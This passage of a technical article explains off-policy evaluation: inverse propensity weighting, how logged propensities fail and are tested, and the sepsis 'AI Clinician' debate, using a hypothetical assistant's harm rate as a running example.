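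They tested this on six policies that had each served a share of live traffic, so the observed click rates could be used as the true values. IPS with the reconstructed weights had an average error of 4.1%, and two doubly robust estimators had errors of about 2%. Choosing between policies was harder, partly because the candidates were nearly tied. Across 50 random samples of the data, IPS identified the best of five new policies 24% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 44% for the better doubly robust estimator. The small average errors are more encouraging for estimating harm, although the experiment measured clicks, and serious harms are usually much rarer.

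### Outcomes that arrive late

At MSN, the site's servers recorded each choice while readers' browsers reported the clicks, so another program had to match clicks to choices. If some actions get faster responses than others, a policy trained on the newest records will favour those actions. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues cite "clickbait" articles, which attract quick clicks. When the researchers made clicks on two popular articles arrive early, the policy's estimated performance was 1.3 times as high in training as in testing. The factor rose to 1.7 with a training method that gave recent records more influence.

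Their remedy is to hold every record for the same length of time, ten minutes at MSN, before using it. If no click has arrived by then, the system records none. This makes the comparison between actions fairer, but a log of harms would still miss any harm that users notice after the waiting period. Someone whose assistant deletes the wrong folder may not find out for a week. If users noticed only 150 of the assistant's 200 harms within the waiting period, the estimate would be 0.75% even with perfect propensities.

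### Several versions in one log

Operators update their systems frequently, so a log often contains decisions from several policies. At MSN, the Decision Service could deploy a new model every five minutes. It records which policy made each decision and uses reproducible random numbers, so engineers can replay any decision exactly. The team used these replays to discover that some data had gone missing.

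Combining records from several policies can bias the estimate even if every propensity is correct. Suppose two versions of the old assistant each handled half of the 100,000 requests. The first always asked on risky requests, and the second acted on 20% of them. Together they acted on 1,000 risky requests and did harm 200 times, as before. Dividing by the second version's propensity gives each harmful record a weight of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, so the IPS estimate is 0.5%. This is half the true rate because the first version's records count towards the total but don't show what happens when the assistant acts on a risky request.

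Agarwal, Basu and colleagues analyse an alternative they call balanced IPS, which divides by the average probability of the action across all the logging policies, weighted by how many records each one produced. Here that average is 0.1, so the weight is 5 and the estimate is the correct 1%. For each action the target policy might take, balanced IPS needs only one logging policy that could also have taken it, whereas ordinary IPS needs all of them to. To calculate the average, the analyst needs the probability that every old version would have given to each logged action, so the operator has to keep the old versions.

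Balanced IPS also varies less from log to log. In an example with one record from each of two policies, one similar to the target policy and one very different, Agarwal, Basu and colleagues calculate a variance of 64.27 for ordinary IPS and 12.43 for balanced IPS. Discarding the record from the dissimilar policy reduces both to 4.27. An estimator that gives more influence to policies that resemble the target has a slightly lower variance, 4.19, but the analyst has to estimate from the data how much influence to give each policy.

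All of this assumes that the policies faced the same mix of contexts, an assumption that *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) states explicitly. Versions that ran at different times may have faced different mixes. If the assistant's second version handled half of all requests but only a quarter of the risky ones, it would have acted on 500 of them and done harm 100 times. Balanced IPS would still use a weight of 5 and give an estimate of 0.5%.

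Conditions can change within days. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's records earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a policy trained on that day's records, and 46% as many on the third. People may also start to respond differently to the same action, and recording the right version and propensity doesn't correct for that.

### Keeping a correct log

The system should log the propensity before it draws an action. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) sets out the order: observe the context, calculate and log the probability, draw the action with exactly that probability, and then record the outcome. The logged number has to be the one the program passes to the random number generator, not an earlier or rounded version.

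*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) followed similar rules in assembling a public dataset of over 103 million advertisements from the company Criteo. Each advertisement showed between one and six products. The system scored every candidate product and drew the products one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the scores of those remaining. Multiplying the probabilities of the products drawn gives the propensity of the whole advertisement.

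The team kept the same logging policy and feature encoding for the entire period. They also recorded the features of every candidate product, including those the system didn't show, because an analyst needs these features to calculate what a new policy would have chosen. They checked the propensities before releasing the data.

To save space, the team kept every advertisement that someone clicked but only a random 10% of the others. Each unclicked record therefore stands for ten:

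Estimated original number = clicked records + 10 × unclicked records

For advertisements with one product, the dataset has about 21 million records, subsampled from about 203 million. The click rate under the logging policy was 0.54%, but an analyst who forgot the subsampling would divide the same clicks by 21 million and get about 5.1%. Because the sampling was random and the rate is known, the analyst can correct for it by dividing each record's importance weight by that record's probability of being kept.

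Developers might store an assistant's log in the same way, keeping all the harmful records and a tenth of the rest. The 100,000 requests would become 10,180 records, and IPS would give a harm rate of 9.8% instead of 1%. Self-normalising would barely help, giving 9.2%. The mistake multiplies every policy's IPS estimate by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a team that only wants to choose the best policy may never notice. It matters much more if the team has to show that a harm rate is below a fixed limit.

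Errors that understate harm are more dangerous than errors that overstate it. If users who suffered harm are more likely to have their conversations deleted, the log understates harm, and the deletion rates needed to correct it may be unknown.

Even a well-kept log can have too few relevant records to evaluate some policies. For Criteo's advertisements with six products, the average of one divided by the propensity was about 3.5 billion, but the log represents only about 130 million such advertisements. An estimate for a policy very different from the one that produced the log could therefore depend on a handful of records.

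### Choosing a logging policy in advance

Operators who know they will want to evaluate other policies can choose the logging probabilities to make this easier. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost look for the probabilities that make the IPS estimate most accurate. If the operator knows the target policy π and the probability μ(a, x) that an action leads to the outcome of interest, the best logging policy is

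π₀(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) · √μ(a, x)

To minimise the variance, which depends on the sum of π² · μ / π₀ over the actions, the logging policy π₀ should favour actions that the target policy π often takes and that often lead to the outcome (high μ). If the operator knows neither π nor μ, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case, but it can be very inefficient. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten most promising items gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 records from uniform choice.

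The best logging policy under this formula earns at least as many clicks as the target policy while it collects the data, which is welcome, but when the formula is applied to harm, the best logging policy does at least as much harm as the target policy. The new assistant would act on half of the risky requests, and acting does harm 20% of the time, while asking never does. Under the formula, the best logging policy would therefore act on every risky request. Over 100,000 requests, this would reduce the standard error from 0.07 to 0.02 percentage points, but it would do harm 2,000 times, compared with 200 for the old assistant and 1,000 for the new one. Such a policy would be acceptable only in a sandbox where the actions have no real effects.

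Giving up some coverage can also improve accuracy. Douglas, Persson and Provost simulated a choice among 100,000 items, with only 1,000 records and a target policy that used 200 of the items. The most accurate estimates came from logging policies that chose among a similarly short list and never tried the rest. Leaving out the other items biased the estimates, but the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. An operator estimating harm has reason to be more careful, because leaving out an action can only lower the IPS estimate of harm.

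An operator can fill gaps in an existing log by collecting more records. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) designs a new logging policy whose records, combined with the old ones, minimize the variance of the estimate. Biswas and Zhu consider an operator who can't design a new policy but can run existing ones for longer, each at a known cost per record. Their method repeatedly finds the target policy whose estimate is least certain, then picks the existing policy that would reduce that estimate's variance most per unit of cost. In simulations and in a test based on data from an AIDS drug trial, the method outperformed standard ways of dividing a budget.

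An operator could include expected harm in the cost of each record, so that the method would use a risky policy only when its records were informative enough to justify the risk. The operator would need a rough estimate of each policy's harm rate in advance. The method also assumes that the logging probabilities are known exactly, so an unrecorded guard could cause it to spend the budget on the wrong policy.

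## Testing whether the logged probabilities are right

Showing that a propensity is wrong takes many records. If the log gives a probability of 0.25 for acting on each of 10,000 risky requests, the assistant should have acted on about 2,500 of them, but it acted on 1,000. All tests of logged propensities compare what the propensities predict with what the system did.

### Counting actions

*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics in Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes two such tests. The paper studies the part of a commercial search engine that corrects misspelled queries. For each query, the system randomly chose which of several corrected versions to search for and logged the probability of that choice. The arithmetic mean test adds up the logged probabilities of one action over all the records and compares the total with the number of times the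 system took that action.

In the assistant's faulty log, the logged probabilities of acting add up to 83,500, with 81,000 from routine requests and 2,500 from risky ones. The assistant acted 82,000 times. Chance typically moves this count by about 100, so a gap of 1,500 is clear evidence of a fault. With only 1,000 requests, the totals would be about 835 and 820, and chance would typically move the count by 10, so the test would probably miss the fault.

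The harmonic mean test divides by the propensities instead of adding them up. For a chosen action a*, it calculates

(1/n) Σᵢ [ 1{aᵢ = a*} / p(a* | xᵢ) + 1{aᵢ ≠ a*} / (1 − p(a* | xᵢ)) ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The result should be close to 2. If p is correct, the system takes a* with probability p and the record then counts 1/p, which averages 1. The other actions also average 1, for the same reason. The faulty log gives 1.96, about five standard errors below 2.

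This test can find errors that cancel out in a count of actions. In an earlier example, half the risky records give a propensity of 0.05 for acting and half give 0.15, so the predicted number of actions is exactly right. But the harmonic mean over the risky requests is 2.34, more than ten standard errors too high.

Li and colleagues ran both tests on about 15 million search result pages from one week in 2013 and found no major problems. The tests had exposed faults in earlier rounds of data collection, and the team had fixed them. They describe these checks as one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation, but warn that the tests detect only some faults.

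A stricter check is to log the seed of the random number generator and replay every draw, as engineers can with the Decision Service. However, this checks only the program that made the draw. If a guard later overrode the choice but the log kept the original, every replay would still match the log.

### The average importance weight

Both of the counting tests need the propensity of a* in every record, including those where the system did something else. With two actions this is one minus the logged number, but with more actions many logs don't contain it. London and Joachims use the average importance weight instead, which needs only the propensity of the action taken. Over many records, it approaches

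E[ π(a | x) / p(a | x) ] = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) · π(a | x) / p(a | x)

If the recorded propensity p equals the true propensity π₀, the two cancel in the expected value of the average weight π(a | x)/p, leaving Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x), which is 1. Self-normalised IPS also relies on this. If the logging policy never takes some action, the expected average falls short of 1 by the target policy's probability of taking that action.

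If the propensities are wrong, the average weight approaches E_π[ϱ], where ϱ is the true propensity divided by the recorded one. Errors on harmless actions affect this average but not the IPS harm estimate. An average far from 1 proves that something is wrong with the log, but the harm estimate may still be right if the errors fall only on harmless actions. If harmful actions are rare, the average can be close to 1 even when the harm estimate has a large error.

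The average weight should be 1 for any target policy, so the evaluator can choose policies that make faults easy to find. London and Joachims propose two tests. The "Uniform" test uses a target policy that gives every action the same probability. If the propensities of the actions taken are right, the average weight equals the average share of actions that the logging policy supports. The assistant that always asked first on risky requests supports only one of the two actions in 10% of cases, so its average should be 0.95.

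London and Joachims use the "Always-Pick-A" test for downstream filtering, where the log keeps the propensities from before the filter. The test runs once for each action, with a target policy that always takes that action. They prove that if a filter removes an action in a share ε of contexts, the average weight for that action is at most 1 − ε. For actions that are never blocked, the average is above 1, because they replace the blocked ones.

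The Uniform test averages over all the actions, so these opposite errors can cancel. London and Joachims give an example with three actions whose recorded propensities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and whose true propensities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The Uniform test gives exactly 1. Testing the actions separately gives 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which shows that the first two recorded propensities are wrong.

London and Joachims measured how often the tests were wrong, using simulated logs of 100,000 records with ten actions. The most common action had a propensity of about 34% and the rarest about 3%. A test reported a fault if the 99% confidence interval for the average weight did not contain 1. On sound logs, Always-Pick-A raised many more false alarms than Uniform, and it raised more as the number of actions grew. This is expected because ten independent tests at the 99% level would raise at least one false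 alarm about 10% of the time. Always-Pick-A raised fewer false alarms when the logs were longer.

They then removed the rarest action from some records, with the logged propensities still correct. Both tests almost always detected the removal if the action was missing from more than about 10% of records. In another simulation, a filter blocked the most common action in some records and the log kept the old propensities. Both tests could detect this even when it affected only a small share of records, and Always-Pick-A was more sensitive. For an action with a propensity of 34%, the 99% margin of error on the average weight is about 0.011, so the test should nearly always detect a filter that affects 2% of records.

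The margin is much wider for rare actions, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The version of the assistant that acted on 0.1% of risky requests did so about ten times in 10,000. If the log gave the probability as 0.2%, the expected count would be 20. Chance typically moves a count of 20 by four or five, so a count of ten would be suspicious but not conclusive.

The test also needs a policy that was not trained on the same log. A policy that has memorised which logged actions had good outcomes can have an average weight far above 1 even if the logged probabilities are right. A policy that copies the logged probabilities has a weight of about 1 on every record, so it passes the test even if those probabilities are wrong.

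### When the weights are too large to test

Lefortier and colleagues calculated average weights for Criteo's advertisements, after correcting for the unclicked advertisements they had left out. They could not use the counting tests, which only work when the list of actions is the same every time, because each advertisement had its own candidate products. Their target policies ranged from the logging policy to one that chose products uniformly at random. The table shows the results for the uniform policy, with 99% confidence intervals.

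| Products in the advertisement | Largest value of 1 / propensity | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,000 | 0.982 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 338 million | 0.931 ± 0.048 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 0.860 ± 0.090 |
| 4 | 9.8 trillion | 0.877 ± 0.389 |
| 5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.373 ± 0.115 |
| 6 | 2.3 quadrillion | 0.506 ± 0.066 |

Every interval except the one for four products excludes 1, which would normally mean that the propensities are wrong or that support is missing. Lefortier and colleagues say the logging policy had full support and attribute the low averages to the extreme weights.

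For example, suppose a target policy takes a certain action half the time, and the logging policy takes it once in a million decisions. In a log of 100,000 records, the action has about a 10% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the average weight is about 0.5. If it appears once, its weight of 500,000 raises the average to about 5.5. The average weight over many logs is 1, but in nine logs out of ten it is about 0.5.

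The confidence interval can't correct for this, because the analyst calculates it from the weights in the log, and the largest weights are usually missing. A result of 0.506 ± 0.066 could therefore come from wrong propensities or from correct ones that are too small for a log of that size. Lefortier and colleagues used only the advertisements with one product for their later comparisons. An evaluator should check the largest inverse propensities before interpreting the average weight. If a few records could change the average by more than the suspected fault would, the test provides little evidence about that fault.

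### How often simple random splits fail

Online experiments offer some evidence of how common these faults are. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product, usually half to each. A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the numbers of users in the data differ from the planned split by more than chance would explain. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, use the standard chi-squared test at LinkedIn:

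(n_t − E_t)² / E_t + (n_c − E_c)² / E_c

Here n_t and n_c are the numbers of users observed with the new and old versions, and E_t and E_c are the numbers expected. The comparison is the same as in the arithmetic mean test, with the planned split as the propensity. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a platform that runs the test before showing any results and reports a mismatch if the p-value is below 0.0005, which corresponds to a value above about 12 in the formula. For the assistant's risky requests, with 2,500 actions expected and 1,000 observed, the formula gives 1,200.

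Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its experiments. At LinkedIn, the share used to be about 10% among experiments whose analysis covered only users the change could have affected. Huang (2021), in *Experimentation Platform at Zalando*, reports that at least 20% of the online retailer's past experiments had a mismatch. These companies had dedicated experimentation platforms, and their propensities were fixed in advance. A log whose propensities change with every request can be wrong in more ways, so an evaluator should expect to find faults fairly often.

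A small mismatch can change the conclusion. Microsoft's MSN team tested an image carousel with 16 cards instead of 12, and people appeared to use the longer one less. But the numbers of users didn't match the planned split. Some people had used the longer carousel so much that a bot-detection program removed them from the data. After the team fixed this, the longer carousel was clearly better.

*Addressing the Challenges of Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (Sajin, Zhou and Gourishetti, 2023) reports that at the delivery company DoorDash, experiments with a mismatch had twice as many statistically significant results as others. The paper also points out that even a small mismatch can cause a large error, because the missing or added users may be very unusual.

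### Testing by slice

The same is true of the assistant. Over all 100,000 requests, the average weight for the new assistant is 0.98. With this many requests, the margin of error is only about 0.001, so a formal test would detect the fault. But someone who only looked at the average might accept a 2% shortfall, even though the harm estimate is 60% too low.

The error is much easier to see on the risky requests alone. The 1,000 records where the assistant acted have a weight of 2 and the other 9,000 have a weight of 0.67, so the average weight is 0.80. The Always-Pick-A test for acting gives 0.94 over all requests and 0.40 over the risky ones. The 0.40 is ϱ for the harmful actions, the factor by which IPS understates their harm. Dividing the estimate of 0.4% by 0.40 gives the true rate of 1%. This correction works only if the error is the same for every risky request, or at least unrelated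 to how harmful acting on the request would be.

Slicing also helps with short logs. In a log of 1,000 requests, the total count of actions was too close to the predicted value to reveal the fault. Among the 100 risky requests in such a log, the propensities predict 25 actions, but the assistant took about ten. That count typically varies by four or five, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15.

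An evaluator who tests many slices will get some false alarms. With Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005, testing 100 slices of a sound log would produce at least one false alarm about 5% of the time. But a strict threshold also makes real faults harder to find. Sajin and colleagues note that if a fault affects only Android users, and Americans are more likely to use Android, a test by country will wrongly flag the United States.

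The DoorDash team fits a regression that predicts each user's assigned version from everything known about the user beforehand. If the assignment was random, none of these characteristics should help the prediction. If a mismatch appears in one country but Android is the real cause, the regression attributes it to Android and not to the country. Mismatches at DoorDash fell by 70% within six months after the team started working on the problem, though the team also introduced alerts and training, and considers the training the most important part.

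An evaluator can adapt this to a log with varying propensities. For each record, the evaluator takes 1 if the assistant acted or 0 if it asked first, subtracts the logged propensity of acting, and tries to predict the difference from the recorded context. If the propensities are right, nothing in the context should predict the difference. In the assistant's log, the risk label would predict it, because the difference averages zero on routine requests and −0.15 on risky ones.

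### Faults that leave every test unchanged

A log can pass all these tests and still give a badly wrong estimate. None of the tests uses the outcomes, so none can detect that a quarter of the harms were discovered too late to be recorded. The tests can also miss a change made to the context after the decision. In the earlier example, another program changed half of the risky labels to routine, while the stored propensities remained correct. This raised the harm estimate to 1.4%, but the average weight stayed at 1 because the new assistant's probabilities still add up to 1 when the analyst calculates them from the wrong label.

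The tests find some faults in the context. If the context includes a mark on the old policy's choice, as in the example with ten articles, a new policy that always picks the marked article has an average weight of 10.

Jeunen and London prove that the average weight also stays at 1 when there is an unrecorded confounder and the analyst estimates the propensities by counting actions in the log. Let u be the missing information and π₀(a | u) the logging policy's true probability. In a long log, the estimated propensity of an action approaches its average over all values of u:

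π̂₀(a) = Σᵤ P(u) · π₀(a | u)

The average weight is then

Σᵤ P(u) Σₐ π₀(a | u) · π(a) / π̂₀(a) = Σₐ [ π(a) / π̂₀(a) ] · Σᵤ P(u) · π₀(a | u)

The last sum is π̂₀(a) again, so it cancels and leaves Σₐ π(a), which is 1. This holds for every target policy that doesn't depend on u, so trying other target policies won't help. The counting tests pass too, because the analyst set the propensities equal to the observed frequencies.

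In their simulation, Jeunen and London compare two policies that each recommend one item to everyone. The broad item earns an average reward of 0.7 from all users. The niche item earns 1 from a niche group that makes up at most half of the users, and 0 from everyone else. The policy that recommends the broad item is therefore always better. The logging policy uses each user's group to choose an item, usually giving the niche item to the niche group and the broad item to everyone else, but the log doesn't record the group.

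Most people who received the niche item therefore liked it. If the groups are equal in size and the logging policy makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, 90% of those who received the niche item belong to the niche group. IPS with the estimated propensities estimates the item's value at 0.9, but its true value across all users is 0.5. IPS correctly estimates the broad item's value at 0.7, so the analyst picks the worse policy. With groups of equal size, this happens whenever the logging policy makes the wrong choice less than 30% of the time. In the simulation, IPS with the true propensities and the recorded group identified the better policy.

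The assistant's log has the same fault if it omits whether a request was risky. As before, the weight is then 0.86 / 0.82 for each of the 82,000 records where the old assistant acted, and 0.14 / 0.18 for each of the other 18,000. The average weight over all 100,000 records is 0.86 + 0.14 = 1.

| Test | Expected if the log is right | Log gives 0.25, all requests | Log gives 0.25, risky requests | Risk missing from the log |
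|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and observed number of actions | Equal | 83,500 and 82,000 | 2,500 and 1,000 | 82,000 and 82,000 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 2 |
| Average weight, new assistant | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Average weight, always act | 1 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Average weight, always ask first | 1 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1 |

The log in the last column passes every test perfectly, but its harm estimate of 0.21% is the furthest from the true 1%. The evaluator can't test the risky requests separately, because nothing in the log identifies them. A related feature that the log contains, such as whether a request involves deleting files, might reveal the fault. If the old assistant acted on far fewer than 82% of the requests with that feature, the propensity of 0.82 can't be right for them. But if the evaluator then re-estimates the propensities for requests with and without the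 feature, the log will pass the tests again, even if the feature doesn't capture all of the risk.

### Running the new system on a small scale

The remaining check is to run the target policy on a small, random share of real requests and compare its results with the estimate. Li and colleagues did this the same week they collected their log. Their estimates of the daily click rate closely matched the rates they measured live, and the differences were not statistically significant. They also tried averaging the outcomes of matching records without dividing by the propensities, but this shortcut produced much larger errors.

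The new policy and the logging policy ran at the same time, so changes in what people searched for couldn't explain a difference between the two. A live trial like this is also an A/B test, so the evaluator should check that the share of requests sent to each policy matches the planned split.

For the new assistant, a trial of 1,000 requests would produce about ten harmful outcomes. If the true rate were 0.21%, the estimate from the log without risk labels, fewer than one such trial in 10,000 would produce ten or more. If it were 0.4%, fewer than one in 100 would. The evaluator has to measure harm directly, because more common outcomes can match the log's estimates even when the harm rate doesn't. For example, the new assistant would act on about 86% of requests in the trial, which is also the estimate from the faulty log.

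The trial would cause the ten harmful outcomes unless it runs in a sandbox or someone approves each action. A small trial also can't confirm that a very rare harm is as rare as the log suggests. If 1,000 requests produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests with no harm. When a trial of that size is too slow or too dangerous, the evaluator can only give a range of harm rates that allows for a hidden factor of some assumed strength.

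## Estimating probabilities that were never recorded: medical treatment data

A doctor who starts a drug records the drug, the dose and the time, but not the probability of making that decision. No program drew the treatment at random, so there is no probability to log. To evaluate a different treatment policy, researchers have to estimate these probabilities, called propensities, from what doctors did for similar patients.

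Much of this research concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They have to keep adjusting both as the patient's condition changes. The data usually come from MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

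### From patient records to weights

The analyst first decides which features describe a patient and how often to update them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used 47 features of 19,275 sepsis patients, including vital signs and laboratory results, and summarised them every four hours. It divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments at every step.

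The features must include every confounder, which no statistical test can confirm, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians what is missing. Condensing the data can also lose information. The team sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a treatment policy from the clusters, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on about 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

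Next, the analyst fits a model that predicts the probability of each treatment from the features. The probabilities themselves must be accurate, not just the choice of most likely treatment. Suppose doctors give vasopressors to a certain kind of patient 70% of the time, but the model predicts 99%. The model correctly identifies the most likely treatment, but it assigns the patients who didn't get vasopressors a propensity of 0.01 instead of 0.3, which makes their weights 30 times too large.

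A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among cases where it gives a treatment a 20% chance, doctors should have chosen that treatment about 20% of the time. The analyst should check calibration on patients whose data were not used to fit the model, and separately for the sickest patients, because the model was fitted to fewer of them.

The analyst then calculates each patient's weight from the estimated propensities, multiplying over all time steps. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias from misestimated propensities can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

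The last step is to inspect the weights. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy that recommends exactly one treatment in each situation, so any patient who received a different treatment at any step gets a weight of zero. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 time steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The team calls these counts effective sample sizes, but the usual formula would give a lower number if the nonzero weights were unequal.

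Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and that spread their probability over several treatments.

### How accurate the estimates have to be

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect of wrong propensities in a simulation where they knew the true ones. An agent moves around a map for 15 steps. At each step it moves one unit in one of four directions or stays still, and random noise shifts its position. It receives a reward near one corner and a penalty near the opposite one. When the team replaced the true propensities with estimates of varying quality, an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%. An error of 0.06 is 30% of a probability of 0.2, and such errors multiply over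 the 15 steps.

Raghu and colleagues then compared four models of doctors' choices on sepsis data. A nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar patients and estimates each treatment's probability as the share of them who received it. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from a reference distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Higher severity scores mean more organ failure.

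| Severity score | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| 5–9 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.269 |
| 10–13 | 0.210 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 14–23 | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 |

The neural network was sometimes overconfident, giving nearly all the probability to one treatment when doctors' choices varied. It did worst on the sickest patients, for whom it had the fewest examples. A nearest-neighbour model reflects doctors' disagreements directly, because its probabilities are observed frequencies. But it gives zero probability to any treatment that none of the neighbours received, so the analyst has to set a small minimum.

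However, the comparison favours nearest neighbours because the reference distribution was itself a nearest-neighbour estimate. Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so the team used the share of each treatment among the 150 most similar cases in a separate test set.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the outcomes of the doctors' policy in the second group, where they could observe those outcomes. In one version the split was random. In the other version, half the patients who never received vasopressors formed one group and everyone else formed the second. The table gives the mean squared errors.

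| Method | Model of doctors' choices | Random split | Split by vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | Nearest neighbours | 2.48 | 2.04 |
| Self-normalised weighting | Neural network | 4.04 | 4.65 |
| Doubly robust | Nearest neighbours | 2.04 | 3.90 |
| Doubly robust | Neural network | 2.02 | 3.90 |
| Outcome model alone | None | 0.177 | 3.87 |

Nearest neighbours roughly halved the error with weighting alone, but the choice of model made almost no difference with a doubly robust estimator. After the random split, the outcome model alone was far more accurate than any method that used weights, which fits Kang and Schafer's warning about adding doubtful weights to a good prediction. The ranking of the models comes from a single dataset, so nearest neighbours may not be the most accurate on others, but the calibration of any model needs to be checked.

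### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Using 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, they sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, estimated how each of 25 treatments moved patients between states, and calculated which treatment gave the best expected survival in each state. They built 500 versions, picked the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

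Komorowski and colleagues scored each survival +100 and each death −100, discounted by 1% per four-hour step. On the test data, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

The second number, 84.5, is suspiciously high. The data cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 steps, so a survivor with a full record scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84. Survivors with shorter records score slightly more. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that almost every patient would survive, but 16.4% of the patients in the test data died in hospital. Gottesman and colleagues did the same kind of check on their own outcome model, which gave a policy a value of 70 when saving every patient would have given only about 50.

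To avoid giving most patients a weight of zero, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. If the 1% is spread evenly, each alternative has a probability of about 0.04%, so a single disagreement with the doctor makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Since every patient now has a weight above zero, the number of such patients is no longer informative, and the analyst needs the full formula for effective sample size.

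The result also depended on how the team modelled the doctors. They kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 clusterings of the data. The AI Clinician's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the clusterings. In the other third, changing only the estimate of the doctors' policy removed this clear advantage.

As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses came closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had graphed the same relationship for a learned policy of their own, a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. All three graphs showed the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale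 of the graphs, so the patients whose doses matched were mostly those who needed little treatment.

### How withholding treatment can look safe

Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the value of giving no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors' in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had also found in their own analysis that never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy under one of the self-normalised estimators.

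*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) explains that leaving out how sick patients are is enough to produce this result. For example, a hospital might have 6,000 patients with mild sepsis and 4,000 with severe sepsis, and its doctors might treat 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

| Patients | Number | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 5,400 | 5% | 270 |
| Mild, treated | 600 | 4% | 24 |
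| Severe, untreated | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Severe, treated | 3,600 | 30% | 1,080 |

Treatment helps both mild and severe cases. Under the doctors' actual treatment decisions, 1,574 patients die, or 15.7%. If doctors treated nobody, 5% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would die, which is 23% of all patients. But if the record omits severity, the analyst sees only that 5,800 patients went untreated and 470 of them died. The analyst then estimates that never treating would give a death rate of 8.1%, about half the actual rate.

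Recording severity fixes this example, but it may not be enough over a whole hospital stay. Suppose severe patients have a 10% chance of going untreated at each of 13 steps, and mild patients have a 90% chance. About a quarter of mild patients will never be treated, but the chance for a severe patient is one in ten trillion, so the log will contain no such patient. Self-normalised weighting divides by the total weight of the patients who were never treated, all of whom are mild cases, so even with perfect propensities it gives their death rate as the estimate for everyone.

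Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician's own estimate benefits in the same way. When a very sick patient dies despite treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no effect on the AI Clinician's score if the AI Clinician would have chosen differently.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that the estimate for the AI Clinician does. If it did, they argue, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time and doctors gave them 17% of the time.

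This rebuts the claim that the AI Clinician learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the policy's estimated value is right. The recommendations came from the model of how patients move between states, while the value was estimated by weighting patients' records. Even when a policy recommends more treatment, most of the weight in that estimate can fall on patients who were likely to survive anyway.

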